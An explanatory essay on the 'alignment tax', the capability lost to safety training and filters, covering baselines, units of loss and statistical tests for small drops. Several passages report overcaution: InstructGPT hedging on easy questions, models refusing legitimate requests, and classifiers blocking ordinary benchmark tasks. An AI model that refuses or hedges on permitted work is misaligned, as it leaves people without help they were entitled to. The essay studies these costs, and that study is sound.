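# When a Loss of Capability Is an Acceptable Price for AI Safety

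## What the alignment tax is and how small losses came to be accepted

The *alignment tax* (or *safety tax*) is the extra burden of making an AI system aligned or safe. It can take the form of staff time, computing power, a later release, or *capability loss*, which means that the system does useful work less well. For example, a chatbot that no longer helps anyone build a bomb might also translate French a little worse than before. Researchers and AI companies often report a capability loss, describe it as small, and go ahead anyway.

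According to the essay *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano popularised the term. Christiano saw two ways to deal with the tax. Companies and governments can find the will to accept it, or researchers can reduce it until it is easy to accept. The early experiments on language models tried to reduce it, and Christiano co-authored one of them.

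### How a language model is made, and where the loss comes from

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In *pretraining*, an algorithm processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make it better at predicting the next word or word fragment. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge but little tendency to do what a user wants. In an example from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), GPT-3 receives a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. It replies with three more requests for stories, which could plausibly come next on a web page.

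*Post-training* is everything that developers do to the model after that. The best-known method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to sample prompts. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine model answers for each of 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a *reward model*, a second network that predicts which answer a person would prefer. Finally, InstructGPT generated answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted InstructGPT's parameters to raise the scores.

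Researchers measure what this did to the model's other abilities with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. DROP, for example, has 9,536 questions about short passages. One passage lists the share of a city's population in each age band, the question is which band had the second most people, and the answer is "25 to 44". The score, called F1, measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the reference answer. Testers can ask the question without examples (*zero-shot*) or after some worked examples (*few-shot*), and this choice will matter later.

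The simplest way a safety method can lower such a score is by making the model forget what it learned earlier. A model's knowledge of French and its good behavior are stored in the same parameters, so a training stage that rewards only good behavior can damage its French. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) treats the tax this way, as damage that one training stage does to the results of an earlier one. A score can also fall because of the test's format. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that reinforcement learning narrows the range of things a model is likely to write. If a benchmark requires a rigid format, the model may then hardly ever produce a valid answer, whatever it knows.

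Training can also make a model too cautious. InstructGPT hedged on easy questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was because they had told their contractors to reward humility. When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed factors such as the density of the cannonball. A model like that has lost very little knowledge, but a user who wanted an answer is still worse off.

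The usual measure ignores these differences in cause. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* writes it as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}; D) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}; D)$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on a set of tests $D$, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the model before safety training and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ the model after it. If accuracy goes from 90% to 88%, the tax is 2 percentage points. If the score goes up, the tax is negative, and some papers speak of an "alignment bonus". Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, calls this the performance tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, to keep it apart from the costs in development effort and in time.

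### The first measurements

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic tested one of the mildest possible interventions on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They first put a 4,600-word prompt before the user's question, leaving the models themselves unchanged. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. They also tested "context distillation", which trains the model to behave as if the prompt were there, so that the prompt can be removed. The tax was easy to measure by running the same test with and without the prompt.

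On HumanEval and QuixBugs, two tests of writing short Python functions, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. Askell and colleagues think the long prompt confused the small models. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a story passage, they found a small alignment tax of about the same size in small and large models. Changes in the formatting of the passages, such as odd spacing and punctuation, moved the score by far more than the prompt did.

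"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" reported that prompts impose "negligible 'taxes' on large models", but warned that heavier interventions might well reduce capability. Its prompt contained no examples of an assistant refusing a harmful request.

RLHF is a heavier intervention, and there the losses were large at first. Ouyang and colleagues trained models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and found that plain RLHF pulled scores down on reading comprehension, on French-to-English translation and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a short text. Their remedy was to keep some pretraining going during the last step. The full training objective, which the algorithm tries to make as large as possible, was

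$$E\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y|x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y|x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{x \sim \text{pretraining text}}\left[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}(x)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The $\beta$ term penalizes the model for drifting from the version trained on the contractors' written answers. The last term counters the loss of capability by rewarding the model for still predicting ordinary text well, and $\gamma$ sets how much that reward counts. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, increasing the drift penalty alone did not fully restore the scores on DROP and SQuADv2, even with $\beta$ at 100 times its default value.

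For the largest model, Ouyang and colleagues report these scores (higher is better throughout):

| Benchmark | Worked examples in prompt | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | none | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| | some | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic (F1) | none | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| | some | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
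| French to English (BLEU, a translation score) | none | 38.92 | 24.16 | 34.28 |
| | some | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | none | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| | some | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE, does a conclusion follow from a text? (accuracy, %) | none | 56.3 | 70.4 | 66.8 |
| | some | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

The paper's abstract describes the losses as "minimal performance regressions on public NLP datasets" (NLP stands for natural language processing). For some results, that is accurate or even overstates the loss. When the prompt included worked examples, the SQuADv2 score fell almost 18 points under RLHF alone, and the remedy restored all of them. Scores on HellaSwag and RTE ended up above GPT-3's. But the zero-shot DROP score fell 14.45 points and recovered only 2.15, leaving the finished InstructGPT about 45% below the model it started from. Most of that loss came before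 any reinforcement learning, since the model trained only to imitate the contractors' answers already scored just 15.79. People remember the abstract, but in the body of the paper Ouyang and colleagues do say that InstructGPT still lagged on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation, and that more work was needed.

Their choice of word is still defensible. With worked examples, the DROP loss shrinks to about 2 points, so the model seems to have kept most of the ability but needed examples to show it. Question answering and classification made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers used the models for, compared with about 57% for open-ended writing and brainstorming. On prompts like those customers sent, contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time, which probably makes giving up points on DROP a good trade for a developer.

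InstructGPT's training mainly made the model more helpful. The team put the user's wishes first during training, and the model would follow harmful instructions in most cases. The best-known low figure for the alignment tax is therefore little evidence of how much capability a model loses when it is taught to refuse.

Bai and colleagues, again at Anthropic, did train for that. Crowdworkers talked with the models and picked the more helpful of two answers, or tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. The researchers trained preference models (their name for reward models) on both kinds of choice and then ran RLHF. They compared the trained models with the raw ones on seven benchmarks, including LAMBADA, HellaSwag, the trivia test TriviaQA and MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters did worse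 after training, a loss the researchers called severe alignment taxes. At 13 and 52 billion parameters, the trained models scored better zero-shot and about the same few-shot, except on TriviaQA. Bai and colleagues gave "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training compromises the capabilities of large models.

The large models gained from RLHF only when the prompt had no worked examples, which suggests that RLHF just made it easier to draw on what they could already do. The coding results fit this reading. RLHF improved the 52-billion-parameter code model on HumanEval, but a good prompt worked slightly better on the same model without RLHF. Bai and colleagues also suggest that RLHF may have affected small and large models differently because they collected their feedback using 52-billion-parameter models, so the data may have suited the large ones better.

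They also found a loss that the seven benchmarks could not measure. When crowdworkers judged helpfulness alone, they preferred models trained only for helpfulness over models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The conflict was smaller in larger models, at least among the preference models. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times the weight, accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter one. They still expected the tension to be real, and wrote that "caution may cut into model performance on the margin".

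### How "minimal" became the usual word

Within about five months, then, three papers from two companies had described the loss of capability as negligible, as minimal, and (in a heading by Bai and colleagues) as "Essentially No Cost to Performance". *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) cites all three together to explain what an alignment tax is. Similar wording has persisted. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adds synthetic documents to the pretraining text to give a model better tendencies from the start, reports "a marginal effect on general capabilities" and expects minor changes to deal with it.

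*Alignment Pretraining* also repeats an argument that Ouyang and colleagues made in 2022. If a safety method greatly reduces performance, developers may not adopt it, and users will have a reason to choose the less safe model. Safety researchers should therefore look for methods with a low alignment tax. This seems right to trend-following researchers and sceptics alike as far as it goes, but it only ranks methods by their tax.

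It gives a reason to prefer a loss of one point to a loss of five, but does not show that a one-point loss is acceptable, or on which tasks it would be.

The reassurance that larger models lose less capability has also weakened. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) found no significant relation between model size and safety tax across 17 models of known size (rank correlation 0.169, p = 0.517). It counts extra refusals on culturally sensitive questions rather than lost benchmark points, so it does not overturn the 2021 and 2022 results, but it does make them risky to apply to other kinds of loss. Averages can also hide large differences between tasks. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that losses from one training method ranged from undetectable on one task to catastrophic on another.

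Many papers rely on the claim that a modest capability loss is tolerable in a deployed system when it improves safety, but this may be more a habit of reporting than a written rule. Ouyang and colleagues never say how many points InstructGPT could have lost before the loss was no longer "minimal", and neither Askell and colleagues nor Bai and colleagues set a limit before they measured. Some sources do give figures. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells developers to stop training when the tax passes an acceptable threshold, "typically 2–5% MMLU regression", which could mean points on the test or a share of the starting score.

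## Choosing the baseline and the unit of loss

A limit such as "2–5% MMLU regression" can't be applied without choosing a baseline model and deciding whether to measure the loss in percentage points or as a percentage of the baseline's score. Either choice can change the size of the loss, and a different baseline can turn it into a gain.

The usual formula, the score before safety training minus the score after it, leaves open what "before" means. In *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on models that write out their reasoning before they answer, the baseline is the reasoning model just before safety training. The notation in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* suggests a model that has only been pretrained, but the experiments start from Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Meta and Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the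 Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) labels models of this kind "Base" in its tables, a word researchers normally reserve for models that have only been pretrained. The taxes in such papers are the capability losses from a further round of training. If Meta's own post-training made its model worse at something, the baseline already includes that loss, so the formula doesn't count it.

### Five possible baselines

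A comparison with the pretrained model captures all the gains and losses from post-training. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared the pretrained version of Qwen3-14B with the instruction-following version. Each answered 200 questions ten times, and a program grouped answers that shared much of their wording. The pretrained model averaged 9.26 groups per question, out of a possible ten, and the instruction-following model averaged 3.58. All ten answers fell into one group on 28.5% of the questions for the instruction-following model, against 1% for the pretrained model. An evaluator who used the instruction-following version as the baseline would have missed this loss of variety, which matters to anyone who samples several answers to see how certain a model is.

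The same baseline can also make alignment training look better than it is. *The Alignment Veto* reports that average accuracy on the culturally sensitive questions that models answered rose from about 0.476 in pretrained models to 0.658 in finished ones. But refusals rose too, and part of the gain may come from models refusing questions they would have got wrong. Neither comparison separates safety training from the rest of post-training, so a developer cannot use either one to measure how much capability a model loses when it is taught to refuse.

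For that, the better baseline is the same model trained only to be helpful. Bai and colleagues made theirs by leaving out the harmlessness training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 says that the company instead trains the harmlessness away afterward, because a model that refuses looks less capable than it is on some tests of dangerous biological knowledge. Anthropic did the same with a later model, Claude Opus 5. The fully trained version refused to help run a harmful influence campaign, so its results didn't measure what it could do. The helpful-only version took on the tasks, and Anthropic found that it was well short of being able to run such an operation by itself.

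Even this baseline retains some caution. In a sample of 2,440 test transcripts, Anthropic found six in which the helpful-only Mythos 5 considered refusing before it went ahead. Anthropic thinks this probably had little effect on its results.

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 also make it possible to measure the loss from filters separately from any loss from training. They are the same model, but Fable 5, the public version, has safety classifiers, which are separate models that check requests and pass flagged ones on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The difference between the two scores is therefore the loss from the filters, and it doesn't include anything that Mythos 5 itself lost in harmlessness training. Anthropic kept the arrangement for their successors in September, according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

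Anthropic's results for Fable 5 can be set beside three baselines. The scores are percentages, with Fable 5's lead or deficit in points in brackets:

| Benchmark | Fable 5 | Without filters (Mythos 5) | Previous release (Opus 4.8) | Competitor (OpenAI's GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks | 84.3 | 88.0 (−3.7) | 82.7 (+1.6) | 83.4 (+0.9) |
| SWE-bench Pro, software engineering | 80 | 80.3 (−0.3) | 69.2 (+10.8) | 58.6 (+21.4) |
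| OSWorld-Verified, operating a computer | 85.0 | 85.0 (0) | 83.4 (+1.6) | 78.7 (+6.3) |

On Terminal-Bench, then, Fable 5 scores lower than it could have, slightly higher than the model customers had before, and about the same as its rival GPT-5.5. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is the least reliable, because the score depends on the software the model uses to issue commands. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% with OpenAI's own Codex software and 83% when Anthropic ran it in the set-up it used for Claude. Harbor, which maintains the leaderboard, got 81% with the same software.

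The previous release is an easy baseline to beat while models are improving quickly. A developer that gains eleven points in a new generation can lose several of them to safety measures and still report progress. Customers can reasonably use this comparison to check whether they will be worse off with the new release, but it doesn't measure how much capability the safety measures removed.

OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) contains both kinds of comparison. In a controlled experiment, OpenAI compared a model trained to refuse harmful requests with one trained to give as much help as safety allows. The second was safer on "dual-use" requests, which can serve good or bad ends, and about equally safe on the others. OpenAI also compared its GPT-5 reasoning model with the earlier o3 and found the newer model more helpful, and safer by 9 points on dual-use requests and 10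 on malicious ones. The controlled experiment is much better evidence for the training method, since a new release differs from an old one in many other ways. But both models in the experiment had safety training, so it doesn't measure how much capability is lost to either method.

Testers must also decide how to handle blocked requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when the testing company Vals AI let Opus 4.8 answer the blocked ones. When Vals AI counted them as failures, the score was 55.56%. Anthropic reports a score of 94.1% for Mythos 5 on the same questions, so the filters lowered the score by about 1 point under the first method and about 39 under the second.

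Some losses are missing from the table. Anthropic reports no separate Fable 5 score on ProgramBench because the classifiers block the benchmark's central task, rebuilding a program from its compiled form. Mythos 5 scored 84–93% on ProgramBench, and Opus 4.8 scored 79–88%. If Opus 4.8 answered everything in Fable 5's place, the loss would be around 5 points, more than on any of the three benchmarks above.

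### Points, percentages and errors

The 2-point fall from 90% to 88% lowers the score by 2.2% and raises the number of errors by 20%, from 10 in every hundred answers to 12. A fall from 50% to 48% is also 2 points, but it lowers the score by 4% and raises the number of errors by 4%. Someone who has to find and repair each wrong answer will probably care most about the change in errors.

The choice can change which loss looks worst. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on examples of safe answers, with these effects (the last two columns follow from the scores):

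| Benchmark | Before | After | Loss in points | Share of score lost | Rise in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, academic subjects | 73.50 | 72.00 | 1.50 | 2.0% | 5.7% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 3.33 | 0.79 | 2.54 | 76% | 2.6% |
| IFEval, following exact instructions | 64.33 | 57.30 | 7.03 | 10.9% | 19.7% |

Instruction-following declined most when the loss is measured in points or in errors. SimpleQA declined far more as a share of its original score, since the model lost three quarters of the few answers it used to get right. But the model was already wrong about 97% of the time, so a user would hardly notice the difference.

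Averages of percentages need care. The paper reports an "average gain" of 33.91% for this training run, which is the mean of ten relative changes, four on safety tests and six on capability tests. Five of the six capability scores fell, and the sixth did not change. One safety score rose from 16.0 to 64.2, an increase of about 300%, which accounts for about 30 of the 34 percentage points. The researchers warn that the average mixes different kinds of test, and they rightly ask readers to look at the individual scores.

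Journalists run into the same problem with gains. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, gave Fable 5 a score of 64.9 on its index. The Batch put the lead over Opus 4.8 at 3.5 percent, while The Decoder's headline was *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much for 5.7 percent more*. Both figures describe the same gap of 3.5 points, which is 5.7% of Opus 4.8's score of 61.4. The Decoder also reports a 2.2% rise in an Elo rating, from 1,890 to 1,932. Elo ratings come from head-to-head contests and have no natural zero, so a percentage change in one is meaningless. On the usual scale, a 42-point lead means winning about 56% of the time.

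The share of tasks affected also matters. Filters rerouted 20.9% of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench trials to Opus 4.8. If they didn't affect the other trials, the whole 3.7-point loss came from the rerouted ones, where the score fell by an average of nearly 18 points. If a developer publishes the starting score, the final score and the share of affected tasks, readers can calculate whichever figure they need.

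### Leike's three taxes and the price in computing power

A benchmark score covers only the performance tax. Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* describes two others. The development tax is what a company spends on researchers, computing, code and paid human feedback to align a model. Leike guesses that for InstructGPT it was 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3, and he thinks most of it would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. The time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one aligned well enough to release. This took about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could do it in three.

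Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had already drawn a similar distinction between performance, cost and date. But his baseline was a safe system's rivals, whereas Leike's is an unaligned version of the same system. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 shows why both comparisons matter. Leike counts its strict safety measures as a performance tax because they made some legitimate uses harder than necessary. He adds that rivals with fewer restrictions spread more widely, but notes that they also differed in other ways.

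A method can have a low safety tax of one kind and a high tax of another. *Alignment Pretraining* counts difficulty of implementation as part of the safety tax, and describes its own method as easy to implement because it fits into existing training and needs no new algorithm.

Leike also proposes measuring the performance tax in computing power, which is easier to convert into money than benchmark points are. If the aligned model needs T% more computing power at the time of use to match the unaligned model's score, the tax is T%. One way to use the extra computing power is "best-of-n", in which the model writes n answers and the developer keeps the best. If the model always has to write two answers instead of one to match that score, the tax is 100%.

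His other example is wrong. If the model needs four answers on 10% of tasks, Leike multiplies 4 by 10% and calls it a 40% tax. A reader pointed out that the other 90% of tasks still need one answer each, so that total computing is 4 × 10% + 90% = 130% of what it was, and the tax is 30%. In general, drawing n answers on a share p of tasks costs

$$np + (1-p) - 1 = (n-1)p$$

in extra computing. Leike's 40% includes the first answer, which the developer would have paid for anyway. His first example, where two answers on every task make a 100% tax, follows the corrected rule.

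The measure works well when a second attempt is likely to succeed and somebody can recognise a right answer. Suppose that a coding model's success rate has fallen from 90% to 88%, that tests catch every faulty program, and that a retry succeeds as often as a first attempt. Retrying about 2.3% of tasks would then restore the old score, so the tax would be 2.3%, not counting the tests. But a model that no longer knows a fact will not recover it by answering again. The loss of variety that *The Alignment Tax* reports makes this worse, because when ten answers are nearly the same, an eleventh is unlikely to help. Making up for such losses could take a very large amount of computing, or no amount may be enough.

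### When nobody would use the baseline

Measuring capability loss against an unaligned model assumes that the unaligned model was worth having. Leike doubts this for pretrained models, which are hard to use. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, people preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. Judged by those preferences, the performance tax was strongly negative, and the points lost on DROP are a loss relative to a product that few customers wanted.

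This is a good reason not to treat the gap from a pretrained model as the loss to a typical user, but it is a weaker reason when a user has a specific task. InstructGPT was worse than GPT-3 at translating French from a few worked examples, so someone who already used GPT-3 that way would lose by switching. An average preference over mixed prompts cannot show that loss. Leike notes that the comparison also ignores content restrictions and other safety measures, which may make a model less useful when it refuses legitimate requests.

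The objection does not apply to the other baselines either. A helpful-only model follows instructions, and Anthropic already supplies the less restricted Mythos 5 to vetted partners who defend critical software. The 3.7-point loss on Terminal-Bench is measured against a product that people use.

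## Telling a real drop from noise

A loss of 1.5 points on MMLU is a difference between two measured scores, and both would have come out slightly differently if the test's writers had picked other questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool that the writers could have used. A developer really wants the score on the whole pool. The typical gap between that score and the one on the sample is the *standard error*. When every answer is simply right or wrong, it is

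$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

where $s$ is the share of right answers and $n$ the number of questions. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score gives a *95% confidence interval*, a range that would include the true score in about 95 of every 100 such tests.

GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths problems, has 1,319 questions. A model that gets 90% of them right has a standard error of 0.83 points and a 95% confidence interval from 88.4% to 91.6%, so a one-point loss could easily go undetected. With the same score on a 30-problem contest, the standard error would be about 5.5 points. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so a single run can't produce a 2-point loss. The formula for the interval also becomes unreliable on tests this small. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a position paper against using it with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints",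 a phrase from that paper's title.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, which is often false. DROP asks several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. When Miller, who works at Anthropic, grouped DROP's questions by passage, the standard error was 1.34 points, three times the 0.44 from the simple formula. InstructGPT lost about 2 points on DROP when the prompt included worked examples. If the two scores being compared were independent and each as uncertain as the one Miller measured, their difference would have a standard error of about 1.9 points, nearly as large as the loss. The 12-point loss without worked examples is far too large for this uncertainty to explain.

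### Comparing the models question by question

The two models answer the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. The last calculation leaves this out, because it treats their scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. If the researcher instead compares the models one question at a time, much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. Miller calls this a "free" gain in precision and recommends it wherever possible.

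Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, worked out the details for compressed models, which developers shrink so that they run more cheaply. The problem is the same as with safety training, since somebody has changed a model and wants to know whether it got worse. Only the questions on which the two versions disagree carry any information about that. If $b$ is the share of questions that go from right to wrong and $c$ the share that go from wrong to right, the loss is $b - c$ and its standard error is

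$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that a model gets 90% on a test with 1,319 questions, and that its answers change like this after safety training (the numbers are invented):

| | Right after training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 86% | 4% |
| **Wrong before** | 3% | 7% |

The score falls by 1 point, with a standard error of 0.73. Treating the two scores as independent would have given about 1.2.

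Kübler and colleagues use a version of McNemar's test. If the model has not become worse, each changed answer is equally likely to be better or worse than before. Here about 53 of 93 changed answers were worse, and chance alone would produce a result at least that bad about 11% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the drop is not statistically significant.

On a larger test, the method can detect losses that a rule of thumb would miss. One compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.79 points over 25,282 questions. A common rule is to ignore any drop of up to 2 points, but under the method, the probability of a drop as large as 0.79 points arising by chance was about 0.002%.

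Kübler and colleagues go too far when they say they can confidently attribute drops of 0.3% to real damage. Their example is a 0.29-point drop in a 70-billion-parameter model, where their three tests gave p-values of 2.5%, 4.6% and 7.6%. Their rule flags a model if any of the three is below 5%, so it could raise false alarms up to 15% of the time.

All of this requires a record of each model's answer to each question. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept individual results but did not link them across the conditions it compared, which ruled out a paired test.

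### Showing that a loss is small

The 95% interval for the invented model runs from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 2.4. Because this includes zero, a paper could truthfully report "no significant difference", and many readers would wrongly take that to mean the loss was negligible. A smaller test would have widened the interval, making the result less significant and the possible loss larger. Singh (2026) points out in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* that a test with few enough questions can't detect any difference.

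Medical researchers have a better method, called a *non-inferiority test*. A new drug that is cheaper than the old one, or has milder side effects, only needs to work nearly as well. Before the trial, the researchers set the largest loss of effectiveness they would tolerate, called the *margin*, and then they try to rule out any loss that large. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes using the test for prediction models that have an advantage a performance score doesn't measure, such as lower cost. Safety can also be such an advantage.

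If $D$ is the true loss and $M$ the margin, the two hypotheses are

$$H_0: D \geq M \qquad\qquad H_1: D < M$$

The test starts from $H_0$, that the loss is unacceptable, and the researcher has to produce enough evidence to reject it. An ordinary significance test starts from no loss at all, so weak evidence favours the developer. With the measured loss written as $\hat{D}$, the researcher may reject $H_0$ at the 5% level if

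$$\hat{D} + 1.645 \times SE < M$$

The left-hand side is the *one-sided 95% upper bound*, roughly the largest loss still compatible with the data. For the invented model it is 1 + 1.645 × 0.73 = 2.2 points, which exceeds a 2-point margin. The drop isn't statistically significant, but a loss of more than 2 points hasn't been ruled out either, so the developer needs to test the model on more questions.

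With the same rates of change, about 1,900 questions would bring the bound below 2 points. A team planning a test should allow for more, because the measured loss will sometimes be larger than the true one. If the true loss is 1 point, a model has only about an even chance of passing with 1,900 questions and needs about 4,300 for an 80% chance. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) is stricter, using 1.96 instead of 1.645, which would raise the invented model's bound to 2.4 points. It sets its 2-point margin in advance, as regulators require in drug trials, but it uses 2 points because its test could not detect anything smaller.

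Singh estimated how many questions researchers need, using public records of how often compressed models' answers change. About 14% of MMLU answers typically changed between right and wrong. For a model with no true loss, Singh's formula then gives 962 questions for a 3-point margin, 2,164 for 2 points and 8,656 for 1 point. Halving the margin quadruples the number. These numbers give an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test, which only has to rule out a loss larger than the margin. Singh mistakenly gives the same 80% for an *equivalence test*, which must also rule out a gain larger than the margin. The chance of passing both parts is about 60%.

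We can apply the same estimate to the 1.5-point MMLU loss in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. If the test used all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, and safety training changed answers about as often as compression does, the standard error would be about 0.3 points. The loss would then be clearly real, with an upper bound of almost exactly 2 points. But safety training might change many more answers than compression does, or fewer.

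A loss can also be statistically significant and still lie within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, compared each model's scores in the two languages. Four models showed significant differences of up to 4.8 points, all within a margin of 10. No statistical test can determine whether 10 points is a sensible tolerance.

### How rarely papers do this

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 94% acknowledged uncertainty, usually in a disclaimer, but they typically reported single figures without intervals.

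Both reviews cover papers that present benchmarks, and neither counts how often papers that propose safety methods report a confidence interval for the capability loss. Some of those papers report none. For example, *Safety for Whom?* (2026), on training a model to refuse certain requests, states that its evaluation code doesn't produce confidence intervals.

Singh checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None came with an equivalence margin stated in advance or with the question-by-question results a reader would need to check the claim.

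Researchers who do state a margin sometimes narrowly miss it. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tested compressed coding models on 542 tasks against a margin of 3 points. For models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the result was p = 0.051, just above the 5% threshold. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) set a margin of 5 points but could show equivalence to Claude Opus 4.6 only at 7, so it limited its claim to "near-parity". In *PRISM* (2026), a reviewer suggested a 7-point margin after the researchers had seen their main results. All five comparisons met it, but the researchers labelled the analysis exploratory, because anyone who has seen the results can choose a margin that those results meet.

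### Repeating the run, and repeating the training

Even an unchanged model can give different answers when it is run again. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B twice with the same command and settings that should in theory have produced identical text, and 1.3% of its answers changed between right and wrong. Changing the hardware or the serving software raised this to as much as 2.8%. The cause is tiny rounding errors that build up during the calculation. The changes mostly cancelled out, so the overall score never moved by more than 0.14 points, though the score on one benchmark moved by 0.53. They also cite other work that found deviations of up to 9% in reasoning models.

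Some of the 7% of answers that changed in the invented example would therefore probably have changed even without safety training. A developer can find out how many by running the baseline twice and comparing the two sets of answers.

Averaging several answers to each question reduces this kind of noise. In Miller's example, where the questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, averaging two answers per question cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. The reduction can't exceed two thirds, however many answers are averaged, because the choice of questions also adds noise. Miller calculates that on a 198-question test, the size of GPQA Diamond, averaging ten answers per question instead of using one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

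Those figures rest on made-up assumptions, and scores above 90% vary less. Even so, a score of 94% on 198 questions has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Noise can't explain the 39-point gap, but it could easily explain the 1-point gap on GPQA Diamond between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions), especially as Anthropic measured one score and Vals AI the other.

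A model's *temperature* setting controls how random its answers are. Miller advises against setting it to zero to get rid of the variation, unless users will run the model that way. Doing so changes the model's behaviour and can make the score less accurate. For example, a question that the model gets right 60% of the time can become one that it always gets right.

Repeated answers from one trained model also don't measure the variation between training runs. Repeating the safety training with the examples in a different order would produce a slightly different model. Singh found a similar effect when comparing two popular compression methods, each of which uses a small random sample of text to adjust the compressed model. In 5 of 8 comparisons, drawing a different sample changed which method scored higher. A developer who wants to release one particular model can test only that model. Researchers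 who recommend a training method for its low alignment tax should train several models, since otherwise they may be reporting one lucky run.

Scoring can matter more than any of this. Singh changed only the program that extracts the final number from a fixed set of GSM8K answers, and the score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. If safety training leads a model to end its answers with a caution, a program that only reads a number at the very end could miss correct answers and record a large capability loss where there is none.

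### Many benchmarks, and the choice among them

Developers usually test a model on many benchmarks. If safety training did no damage and they ran 20 independent tests at the 5% level, they would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence in each test. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a ranking of nine models on MMLU, which gives 36 pairs to compare. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant.

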